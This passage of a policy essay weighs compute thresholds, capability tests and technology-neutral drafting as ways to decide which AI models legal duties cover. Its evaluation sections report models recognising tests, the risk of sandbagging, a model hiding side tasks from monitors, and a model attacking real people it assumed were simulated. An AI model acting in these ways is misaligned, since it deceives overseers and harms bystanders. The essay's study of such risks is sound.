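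The Commission counts the compute used for discarded samples but not for failed experiments. It reasons that a developer has to generate a hundred samples to pick the best ten, so the other ninety contribute to the result, whereas a failed experiment contributes only what the researchers learn from it. This distinction is harder to apply when a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the best. All ten runs count if the rejected versions are like discarded samples, but only one counts if they are like failed experiments. The two totals differ by a factor of ten, which is also the gap between the EU and Californian thresholds.

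Training after the main run used to add little to a model's total compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of it, supervised fine-tuning, added only about 1% to the compute for Llama 3 405B. But the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of its compute for R1, a model designed for reasoning, on this later phase. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training software reinforces the approaches that score well. If a developer used 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining and the later phase made up 20% of the total, the total would be about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 only because the later phase counts.

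In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler recommended focusing on pretraining compute. They argued that this fits the evidence on scaling and saves developers from measuring again after every round of fine-tuning. But this simpler measure becomes less informative as developers move more of their compute into later phases. Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, admit that a year earlier they would not have predicted DeepSeek's shift in that direction. They would count the later training but let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of the total.

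A model can also be trained further after its release. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after pretraining starts as development of the same model. A provider whose model is below the threshold must therefore keep tracking its total training compute and notify the Commission if an update takes it over. Releasing a new version doesn't restart the count. However, the recital mentions only work to improve the model "prior to deployment", so a provider might argue that later training does not count. Only the EU's Court of Justice could settle that argument authoritatively.

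The result can also depend on who does the extra training. If the provider of a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP adds another 2 × 10^24, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^25 and the provider must notify the Commission. If a customer does the same training independently, the added compute is less than a third of the original and normally nobody has to notify the Commission. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's interface, it may be unclear whether the training counts as the customer's or the provider's. The Commission suggests that control of the model's parameters may be an important factor.

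### Checking a developer's figure

Outsiders can check compute more easily than many other facts about a model, because large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity. Even so, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that none of the EU, the US and the UK had an independent technical way to verify developers' compute figures.

Cloud companies' billing records are the most practical check at present, since they show which chips a customer used and for how long. They don't cover a developer's own data centre, and no single company's records reveal a training run split between several providers. Counters built into the chips could fill these gaps. But Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take about four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

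Regulators can do some checking without new hardware. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring both the parameter-based and the hardware-based estimate, since a large gap between them may reveal an error. They also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute and protecting employees who report undeclared training. Some outside check matters because when companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them, many may conclude that it does not, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes from experience with an AI law in New York.

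### Compute as a first filter

Even an accurate total for training compute is a weak guide to risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* objects that training compute doesn't account for how developers distribute their models or how people adopt them. A model that anyone can download and modify has the same total as an identical one that its developer keeps behind safeguards. Developers also use very different amounts of compute for different kinds of model, such as text and image generators. The report concludes that legislators should not use compute thresholds alone. If legislators use them at all, the thresholds may work best as an easy first filter for finding developers that deserve closer attention.

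Erben and colleagues, who defend compute thresholds, agree that the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened, but still consider compute the best proxy for capability available before a model's release. They would use it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They argue that the threshold does not have to classify every model correctly, because the Commission can designate models the threshold misses.

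This is a reasonable standard for a filter. Regulators can tolerate false alarms if the closer look is quick and cheap, but far fewer misses, because they may never look at the models the filter doesn't flag.

A regulator using a compute threshold will probably catch most models that are advanced in general, but miss some that have a single dangerous skill. Erben and colleagues report that compute is somewhat useful for predicting a model's average performance across many tasks, but does not reliably predict its performance on a particular one. They describe a model with only 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a test of mathematical reasoning rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% of its original training compute. Small models like this still seem to lack the flexible reasoning of larger ones.

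Compute thresholds miss the specialised biology model, which falls below both the EU's systemic-risk threshold and California's. The Commission can't designate it either, because it can designate only general-purpose models. A lower threshold for biological models would cover this case, and President Biden's order included one before President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. But legislators would have to know in advance which specialised models need a lower threshold.

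False alarms are a growing problem in the EU, where the provider of a model that crosses 10^25 FLOP takes on the full duties at once and keeps them while it argues for an exemption. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with these duties. Its safety chapter was drafted on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet them, according to the drafters' introduction on artificialintelligenceact.eu. But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the coming months.

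Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP so that regulators can concentrate on a manageable number of models. This would match California's threshold, and the presumption would no longer apply to the 400-billion-parameter model. The Commission would then need another way to find any dangerous models between the old and new thresholds. A higher threshold suits a regulator that wants to monitor frontier models, but not one that wants to cover every model with a given level of capability, because developers need less compute over time to reach it.

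The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which asked experts about 98 statements, found that they generally supported having several types of threshold for different purposes but disagreed about the role of compute.

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold and add benchmarks for high-impact capabilities without a new Act. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports, citing an internal note, that the Commission made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year but gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. Bertuzzi reported that, as of April, the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold.

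## Can the law use measured capability as the trigger?

A compute figure can be a sign that a model may be dangerous, but it doesn't show which dangerous things the model can do. Testers can find out more by giving the model dangerous tasks, or safer ones that resemble them, and a law could base duties on the results. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already make some of their own decisions this way. Toh and Jain note in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) that each company has published a framework in which crossing a capability threshold triggers stronger security and tighter controls on release.

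### How a developer builds a threshold

To build a capability threshold, a developer names a dangerous ability, chooses tests to serve as a proxy for it, decides what score would be worrying, and specifies the safeguards a model with that score needs.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1 defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of the world-leading specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit.

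Nobody can safely test these abilities by having people make weapons, so Anthropic uses substitute tests. For CB-1, it decides in advance what result would be notable, then runs three automated tests.

| Test | Notable result | Mythos 5.1's result |
|---|---|---|
| Two long tasks on planning how to acquire a virus | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions that include images | At least 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
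| Designing DNA fragments that evade suppliers' screening | Meets all five criteria for all ten viruses by at least one method | Met all five for one virus |

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 may have CB-1 capabilities and treated it as if it did. It gave the DNA test little weight. Anthropic warns that the test's automatic grading may reject designs that would produce a working virus and accept some that would not, and it plans to retire the test.

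For CB-2, Anthropic relies heavily on human judgement. Experts developed attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (no better than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). None of the experts gave it a 4, and the biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

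Another exercise produced a more worrying result. Biologists working with experts on language models had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three had only general microbiologists, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. This suggests the model can replace a good deal of specialist knowledge. Anthropic still concluded that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, because it had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

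The safeguards for CB-1 include software that blocks dangerous exchanges as they happen, a programme that pays people to report weaknesses, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic does not have to impose the same restrictions on every user. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial research can apply for access to Mythos.

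### Judgements close to the line

Developers have often applied safeguards without establishing that a model had crossed a threshold. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company released that model with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. In July 2025, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it would treat that product as having "High" biological and chemical capability, which activated the safeguards for that level.

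Anthropic's more recent decisions have concerned CB-2. It judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached this threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 placed that model at CB-1 but not CB-2, because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. Anthropic still applied expanded biology safeguards to the general release of both models.

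In November, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but complained that Anthropic had not said what higher number would have changed its mind. In the evidence he quotes, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. He expects a model to advance suddenly at some point and doubts that this method would detect it beforehand.

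Anthropic has also become less committed to fixed thresholds. *Section 2*, a reader's notes on an earlier model's system card, says the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on whether a model crosses a threshold and more on overall risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and for automated AI research. If a legal duty depends on a threshold, the company that owes the duty shouldn't be able to change that threshold at will, though it may be right to revise its own thresholds as it learns more. A court also needs to be able to tell when a model has crossed the legal threshold.

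### Capability as a legal test

The EU AI Act already contains a legal test of capability. Its standard of "high-impact capabilities" compares a model with the most advanced ones, and the Act calls for applying it with appropriate technical tools, including benchmarks.

Unlike CB-1, this test isn't tied to a specific danger. A model that was superb at mathematics and law but useless at virology could meet it. The standard also rises as the best models improve, so an older model might no longer qualify even though it is just as useful to someone making a weapon.

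When the Commission decides whether to designate a model below the compute threshold, it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or related measures such as cost, time and energy use;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- benchmarks and evaluations, including how readily the model learns new tasks, how autonomously it works and which tools it can use;
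- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it;
- the number of registered end-users.

Only the item on benchmarks and evaluations is mainly about measured performance. The annex sets no threshold score and doesn't say how much each criterion should count. This lets the Commission respond to an unusual model that a fixed score would miss, but makes it harder for a provider to predict whether its model will be designated. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but not until six months after the decision.

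California's SB 53 lets large frontier developers set their own capability thresholds. Each must publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and the state can seek penalties if the developer doesn't follow it. The developer may change its thresholds if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. Test results can therefore have legal consequences in California, but the legislature hasn't decided what result is too dangerous.

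### Testing may come too late

A developer can't test a model before it exists. By the time the results arrive, a thief may have copied the model, or staff may have used it inside the company. If a developer learns at the end of training that its model could help someone build a weapon, it is too late to protect the training run.

Lawmakers can deal with much of this problem by using a cheaper trigger to require testing before a model's capabilities are known. Toh and Jain rank three measures of capability from least to most costly and accurate: training compute, benchmarks, and tests for dangerous capabilities. They would use compute to set a minimum level of control, which better evidence could raise.

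A law could follow the same sequence. A developer planning to use more than a certain amount of compute would have to secure the training run and schedule tests. The test results would determine which further safeguards the developer needed. In the earlier example, the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model would know before training that the run would cross a testing threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations.

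Tests can also start before training ends. Anthropic evaluates several snapshots of a model during its development. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice provides for lighter tests at set points, which a developer can define by the compute used so far. If an early snapshot scored just below a worrying level, the developer could tighten security before continuing. An ability might still appear between tests, so they need to be closer together as scores approach that level.

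If a simple threshold decides which models get tested, dangerous models that fall below it will be missed. The specialised biology model would never be tested unless legislators set a lower threshold for biological models, even though directly testing its ability to redesign viruses might be the best way to identify it as dangerous.

### Tests can understate what a model can do

A model with the relevant knowledge may still score low because it refuses to help. Anthropic therefore ran its expert exercises and CB-1 tests on a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training, though even that version occasionally refused or underperformed.

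A model's measured capability also depends on who tests it and what software they use. Anthropic asked some of its science fellows to plan an attack using Mythos 5.1, and they found that they needed their own expertise to get useful answers. Testers without that expertise might underestimate how much the model could help a trained biologist. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, teams in the Mythos 5.2 exercises ran into significant operational problems, some of which may have come from the software around the model. With better software, the same model might have produced better plans.

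A safety margin can allow for errors like these. If a score of 0.8 would indicate a serious danger and evaluators think their tests could be 0.1 too low, a regulator could require safeguards from 0.7. If the evidence doesn't support a precise number, the regulator could treat the model as dangerous until the developer rules out the danger, much as Anthropic did with Opus 4. The EU's Code of Practice asks companies to define risk levels in terms of measurable capabilities and to include a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

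Margins hinder legitimate users. Anthropic chose a wider one for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards and acknowledges that they will block some harmless requests. Restricted access for vetted researchers reduces this problem, but someone has to vet them. A regulator also has to choose the margin without knowing how far the tests fall short, so it still has to use some judgement.

### Models increasingly recognise tests

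A harder measurement problem arises if a model behaves differently because it thinks it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 and reported that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

An alignment evaluation measures how a model tends to behave, for example whether it sabotages its work when it has the chance. If the model detects signs of a test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of what it would do elsewhere. A capability test measures what the model is able to do, and recognising the test doesn't give a model knowledge of virology that it lacks. A high score on a well-designed capability test is therefore good evidence of ability even if the model recognises the test.

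A low score is less reliable, because a model that recognises a capability test could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The 96% figure makes it harder to assume that a model is unaware of being tested, which matters most when a developer wants to use a low score to escape a duty. The figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 sandbagged, or even that its suspicions changed its behaviour. It also comes from alignment tests, so it can't be read as the rate at which the model would recognise a virology exam.

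Other evidence suggests that a model's awareness of being tested can affect its choices. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to detect this awareness from activity inside the model. In 43% of the transcripts from automated behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2, and 36% of those for Opus 5.5, the investigators linked the awareness to a particular choice the model made. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether it made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

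Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, warns that a model capable of deception might appear harmless in tests and behave differently after release, and that more capable models will probably be better at hiding their awareness. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored Mythos 5.1, but that result is less reassuring because Anthropic also found the model to be among the best it had tested at controlling its written reasoning and completing hidden side tasks undetected.

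A safety margin works poorly against sandbagging, since a model that was hiding an ability could score close to zero. Evaluators would instead need to look for signs of concealment, such as evidence inside the model that it was holding back. A law could also let a high score impose duties but not let a low score remove them without supporting evidence. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) make an equivalent recommendation about behaviour in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, which studied an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who were not part of an AISI cybersecurity test. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when a model thinks the situation is a simulation.

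### A reason not to look

If a company owes expensive duties only when it finds a dangerous ability, it has a reason not to look for one. Without falsifying any results, it could skip the tests or give the model too little time, poor tools or inexperienced testers.

A company can also interpret borderline evidence in its own favour. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 hadn't crossed its threshold for automated research, partly because AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's AI progress. Mowshowitz reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later estimated that AI research inside Anthropic had accelerated by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either, and Mowshowitz disagreed. When estimates are this close to the threshold, the choice of estimate can decide whether the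 duties apply.

If the law requires providers to test every model above a compute threshold, they can't choose to leave its capabilities unmeasured. The law can go further by presuming that a model above the threshold is capable enough to trigger the duties. The EU does this and requires the provider to supply the evidence for an exemption, so a provider without test results remains bound by its duties. This gives providers a reason to test, but also a reason to want low scores, so the regulator needs some control over how the tests are run.

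Outside evaluators could supply that control, but their current arrangements with developers often give them little power. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, with 10 business days of access, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary. METR was gathering evidence about the model's effect on AI research and did not set out to verify whether the model had crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto the review's publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They also expected different terms in future. Still, a law that relied on outside evaluators couldn't let the company under review veto publication.

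Toh and Jain propose that an independent body certify a model's level. They object that developers can classify their own models quickly but nobody verifies the result, and that thresholds written into law are authoritative but coarse and slow to change. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose ways to make such bodies independent. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of only checking the company's, disclose their financial ties, and wait a set period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Another body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

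Brundage and colleagues also distinguish four levels of assurance, according to how much an auditor has to take on trust. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and want the leading companies to move soon to the next, where auditors would see more confidential information and rely less on company statements. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and they say neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

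## What does the technology neutrality debate show?

Lawmakers had to choose between regulating functions and regulating technologies long before anyone proposed a compute threshold. They wrote rules for telephones, wiretaps and recorded music, but people kept switching to new devices. Many lawmakers came to favour technology neutrality, the principle that a law should regulate functions or effects without naming a particular technology. Ojanen (2025), in *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*, dates the principle's rise in the EU to the late 1990s and its first appearance in EU legislation to the telecommunications rules of 2002.

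Attaching obligations to functions fits the principle of technology neutrality well. For example, a duty on anyone who ranks job applicants by computer applies whatever software does the ranking. A compute threshold fits the principle badly because it depends on how the developer made the model. Capability thresholds are harder to classify. They single out certain models, but they are neutral about how the developer gave a model its abilities. The older debate is therefore most useful for judging compute thresholds and less useful for choosing between functions and capabilities.

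### Three meanings

People who call for neutrality may want different things. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) distinguishes three meanings of the word.

- **Equal treatment.** Technologies that do the same job should face the same rules. The law states the result it wants and lets companies choose how to achieve it.
- **Laws that last.** Legislatures can't rewrite a statute every six months, so they should word it to survive changes in technology.
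- **No picking winners.** The state should not steer innovation. Kamecke and Koerber (2008) find this meaning in EU telecoms law, where the market is supposed to decide which technologies succeed.

Only equal treatment and durability help to decide who should owe AI safety duties. A perimeter is bad if it treats equally dangerous systems differently or soon stops tracking danger. The rule against picking winners is about competition between products, and Kamecke and Koerber argue that nobody can tell whether a policy follows it without an economic analysis of the policy's effects. The rule also gives little guidance on safety, because customers may buy a product that endangers other people. A compute threshold might push developers towards methods that need less compute. For safety law, the main problem would then be unequal treatment, because developers of equally capable models would owe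 different duties.

Meyers and colleagues accept that a law may single out a technology if a technical criterion is a reasonable proxy for risk. On this view, critics of a compute threshold need to show more than that it is not neutral. They need to show that compute is a poor proxy for risk, which they could argue without mentioning neutrality.

### What neutral drafting can promise

Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, found that supporters of the principle used it in several different senses, and asked whether it achieves what legislators want. He identified three aims: making law future-proof, treating online and offline conduct alike, and encouraging people to develop and adopt the regulated technology. These aims can conflict, even among people who all ask for a "future-proof" law. As Ojanen points out, those who want a law to last want it to extend to new technologies,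 while those who want to encourage innovation usually want to limit its scope.

Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, makes a more modest claim for neutrality. He thinks legislation should be abstract enough to last but still give people enough legal certainty. The right balance depends on factors such as the law's goal, how fast the technology is changing and how urgently people need certainty. Legislators can put general rules in a statute and details in lower-level rules, or mix abstract and concrete rules and review them periodically.

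The trade-off that Koops describes is real but not universal. In *Structuring Techlaw*, Crootof and Ard (2021) distinguish a rule's neutrality from its precision. A ban on noise above 50 decibels at night is precise, and it is also neutral because it applies to leaf blowers and loudspeakers alike. A rule that people using leaf blowers must "exercise courtesy" is specific to one technology but vague. The noise rule can be both durable and clear because an inspector can measure what the law is meant to prevent. If regulators could measure a model's danger as easily as noise, they could write a similar rule for AI and would have little need for a compute threshold. Current capability tests are far less reliable than noise measurements, so AI legislators still face the trade-off.

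Rules about results also cost more to follow. When the law requires a result rather than a certain component, a company may have to guess which technology would achieve it. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (Maxwell and Bourreau, 2015) notes that this is especially hard for small companies. Some neutral regulations therefore give examples of technologies that comply. This makes them easier to follow, though the examples can go out of date even if the rule does not.

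### The limits of wording

In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) asks why law so often seems to lag behind technology. She finds the same four problems in all her examples, which range from railways to genetic testing.

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| New conduct needs a law of its own | Railways brought new physical dangers for workers and local communities |
| Nobody is sure how an existing law applies | After in vitro fertilisation, a child's "mother" could be the woman who supplied the egg or the woman who gave birth |
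| An existing law covers too much or too little | American disability law protected people with a current impairment, but perhaps not people whose genes made a future illness likely |
| The reason for a law disappears | A California law of 1872 presumed that a husband living with his wife was her child's father unless he was impotent, but blood tests later gave better evidence |

A need for new law arises when existing law has a coverage gap, and the last two problems correspond to over- or under-inclusion and to obsolescence. Bennett Moses deliberately leaves out evasion, in which someone tries to get round a rule, as a lawyer does by finding a tax loophole. Railways, by contrast, were not invented to escape the law of carriers.

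She then tests whether better drafting could prevent these problems. Suppose a legislature wants safer roads and requires every car to have anti-lock brakes. This is unfair to makers of other brakes that work equally well, so the legislature instead requires cars to stop within a certain distance on a wet road. Then someone invents a car that stops slowly but bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. The legislature could instead ban cars that cause harmful collisions, but that rule might not cover a still stranger vehicle. The most general law would tell everyone to act so as to preserve human life. It would never become obsolete, but it would be too vague for car makers to use in designing a car.

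Bennett Moses concludes that drafters should use the most general goal that still works in practice. A few goals, such as limiting a company's market power, work when stated very generally, but most don't. "Prevent catastrophic harm from AI" is like the law about preserving life. Nobody would dispute it, but a developer couldn't tell from it which tests to run. The legislature has to be more specific, and each added detail brings in assumptions about how the technology works.

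Bennett Moses' solution is to expect neutrality from the legal system as a whole. A statute can set the goal and let an agency write the details, which the agency can change faster than a legislature can. Courts can interpret old words in light of their purpose, and law reform bodies can look for problems before they reach court. These measures would help, but an agency can update a rule only within the limits of its powers. In her example, an agency with power over vehicles couldn't regulate a way of travelling that used no vehicle. The European Commission has the same kind of problem, because its power to designate models doesn't cover the specialised biology model.

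### The argument for specific laws

Paul Ohm, an American law professor, rejected neutrality as a general principle in an article for Texas Law Review's *Law at the Intersection of National Security, Privacy, and Technology* (2010). The article was about the statutes that limit how police and intelligence agencies intercept communications. Supporters of neutral surveillance laws said these laws treat similar technologies consistently, keep up with change and spare Congress technical questions it understands poorly.

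On consistency, Ohm replies that the only sound rule is to treat similar technologies alike and different ones differently. A court deciding whether border guards may search a laptop as freely as a pad of paper has to compare how much private information each is likely to hold. If it then adds that the law ought to be neutral between laptops and paper, it counts the similarity twice. This objection is convincing, and it also applies to dogmatic supporters of technology-specific rules. If a small model is as dangerous as a huge one, that is already a reason to treat them alike.

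Neutral laws do continue to apply as technology changes, but Ohm thinks they can end up covering too much. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires telecommunications carriers to design their systems so that police can carry out lawful wiretaps. Congress was mostly worried about digital telephone switches, but it wrote the law in general terms. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended it to broadband and to internet calling services that connect to the phone network. Libraries and universities objected that they might have to build surveillance access into their own networks, but a federal appeals court upheld the decision. Congress had hardly discussed broadband or internet calling, and the evidence it had gathered was about something else.

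Ohm also argues that neutral surveillance laws usually leave difficult questions to the executive branch rather than to experts. The executive branch carries out the surveillance and tends to want more of it. A law about a specific technology gives agencies only limited permission, so they have to return to Congress when people move to a new technology. Ohm calls this a technology sunset, by analogy with laws that expire on a set date. He prefers it to a set date because the law lapses when circumstances have changed.

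This mechanism depends on somebody wanting a new law. The government often wants one in surveillance, and it has no trouble getting Congress's attention. AI developers whose new methods took them below a compute threshold would have no reason to ask for a lower one. The pressure would have to come from a regulator, the public or rival companies still covered, and a harm that hasn't happened yet may not produce much pressure.

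Ohm also admits that specific laws are safe only if more general laws apply once the specific ones lapse. For surveillance, he relies on the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which prohibits unreasonable searches whatever device the police use. Its uncertain scope makes government lawyers cautious about new methods even when no statute covers them. The Fourth Amendment doesn't restrain private AI companies. The nearest equivalent for them is negligence law, which lets people sue a careless company after it has hurt them. That may be adequate for a faulty product, but it is a poor fallback for a theft of model weights or an engineered epidemic, where damages would come too late and might exceed what any company could pay.

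### The hidden costs of neutral copyright law

American copyright law is one of the longest-running examples of technology-neutral drafting. The Copyright Act of 1976 protects works in any medium "now known or later developed". Greenberg (2016), in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, argues that this wording has drawbacks that its supporters overlook. Linford (2016) sets out Greenberg's argument in a partly sympathetic reply, *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing*.

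Greenberg's first concern is that when Congress decided in 1976 to apply copyright to technologies it couldn't imagine, it couldn't know whether doing so would help or hurt. Even the people with the most at stake can misjudge this. Film studios fought the home video recorder in court, then came to rely on video cassettes for much of their income.

Greenberg also thinks neutral laws leave unusually many borderline cases in doubt, and that the doubt lasts longer because Congress assumes a neutral law needs no updating. Judges then have to fill in the technical detail. Napster, Aimster and Grokster all let people download music without paying, but courts found them liable on different legal grounds, partly because the systems worked differently. He also calls neutrality something of a pretence, because it extends rules made for established businesses to newcomers with different business models.

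He would replace the neutral wording with rights tied to listed categories of technology. An agency would decide whether a new device belonged to a listed category. If it didn't, its maker could in most cases still use copyrighted works for a fee set by the agency.

Linford accepts much of the criticism of technology neutrality but doubts that a list of categories would help. He argues that it would replace one unclear boundary with many, and that the agency would have to make the same difficult comparisons that judges make now. He also denies that neutrality is a pretence, since Congress openly chose to apply old rules to new technologies.

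Linford's first objection is strong against laws that classify technologies by description. It is weaker against a numerical threshold, which has a fairly clear boundary once regulators have settled how to count. He also doesn't refute Greenberg's point about updating, which matters more for AI. If legislators believe that a law will adapt by itself, they have less reason to check whether it has.

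### Skype and the EU's definition of a communications service

The EU's 2002 telecommunications directive defined communications networks and communications services in terms that looked equally neutral, but only the network definition continued to work well as technology changed. The directive defined a network broadly, as a system for conveying signals by electromagnetic means, whatever information the signals carry. Meyers and colleagues report that this definition later accommodated many new technologies. The directive defined a service as one normally provided for payment and consisting "wholly or mainly in the conveyance of signals" over such networks.

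In 2002 the obvious example of a communications service was an ordinary phone call. The phone company both sold the call and carried the signal, so it made no practical difference which activity the definition mentioned. Skype, which let people make calls over the internet, separated the two. Its users paid another company for the internet connection that carried the signal, and Skype supplied the software that set up the call. To the people talking, it was still a phone call, but it was doubtful whether Skype mainly conveyed signals, as the definition required.

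Meyers and colleagues describe internet calling services such as Skype as falling outside the definition. But in 2019, in a dispute between Skype and the Belgian telecoms regulator, the EU's Court of Justice held that SkypeOut, a paid feature for calling ordinary phone numbers, was a communications service, because Skype charged for the calls and had agreements with phone companies to deliver them. The ruling did not cover free calls between Skype users. The following week, the court held that Gmail was not a communications service, because internet providers and network operators handled most of the message transmission.

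Some duties therefore applied to phone companies but not to internet services that did the same job. Meyers and colleagues call this a constant source of recrimination. They add that it may have had one benefit, because lighter regulation helped new companies compete with the old telephone monopolies.

The European Electronic Communications Code of 2018 replaced the definition. It kept the conveyance of signals as one kind of communications service and added another, the interpersonal communications service, which lets people exchange information directly with recipients they choose. A free Skype call fits this description no matter who carries the signal. The Code therefore covers services that don't use phone numbers, but places lighter duties on them than on phone companies.

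Skype is an example of how a legal definition can become obsolete. Internet calls were cheap and convenient, so people would have used them whatever the directive said. The definition failed because its drafters had described the function by how companies performed it in 2002. They fixed it only 16 years later, when traditional phone calls were already in decline.

CALEA is another technology-neutral law that had to be applied to internet calling. In 2005, the FCC extended it to internet calling services that connect to the phone network, 14 years before the EU court ruled on SkypeOut. What a law covers evidently depends not only on neutral wording but also on which technical details the drafters included and whether a regulator has the power to reinterpret them.

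### Wiretaps and digital tapes

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) used openly technical categories, with different rules for wire and radio communications. If American agencies intercepted a wire communication inside the United States, the Act applied as long as one party was in the country. For radio, which included satellite links, it applied only if the sender and all the intended recipients were in the country. A call between someone in Ohio and a suspect abroad could therefore be covered if it travelled by cable but not if it travelled by satellite.

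Officials in the Bush administration told Congress that almost all international calls had gone by satellite in 1978 but that most now went through fibre-optic cables. The Act had therefore come to cover foreign surveillance that Congress had meant to exclude. Congress passed a temporary fix in 2007, and in 2008 it removed the distinction between satellite and cable for surveillance aimed at foreigners abroad.

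On this account, FISA became obsolete and over-inclusive. But the history is disputed. Two civil liberties advocates testified that American phone companies had relied on undersea cables as well as satellites throughout the period. David Kris, who later ran the Justice Department's national security division, also found the administration's account exaggerated. Ohm could not establish which side was right. He suggests that Congress may have failed to investigate properly because it put too much faith in technology neutrality. If so, the case only partly supports his own theory. The law's specific wording did bring lawmakers back to the subject, but they may have rewritten it based on an inaccurate history.

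The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 is a clearer example of ageing. Congress passed it to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, which at the time meant digital tapes. People then began copying music over the internet instead, and Bennett Moses found in 2007 that the Act had failed to provide compensation for the vast amount of copying online. Unlike FISA, it had become obsolete by covering too little. The failure was obvious and the music industry had good reason to complain, but 15 years after Congress passed the Act, it still didn't cover most digital copying. Lawmakers may therefore fail to act even when a technology sunset shows that they need to.

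### Synthetic nicotine

Companies sometimes redesign a product to escape a definition. In 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco products, which it defined as products made or derived from tobacco. In 2016 the agency extended its rules to e-cigarettes, whose nicotine normally came from tobacco leaves. The FDA later told Puff Bar, a popular brand of disposable e-cigarette, to take its flavoured products off the market. In 2021 Puff Bar switched to synthetic nicotine, which is made in a laboratory. Customers were still inhaling nicotine, but the company could argue that it no longer sold a tobacco product.

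In March 2022 Congress extended the definition of "tobacco product" to products containing nicotine from any source. This brought in synthetic nicotine, but the definition still depended on what the product contained. By 2024 some companies were selling e-cigarettes with 6-methyl nicotine, a slightly different molecule, and claiming that the law did not cover these products.

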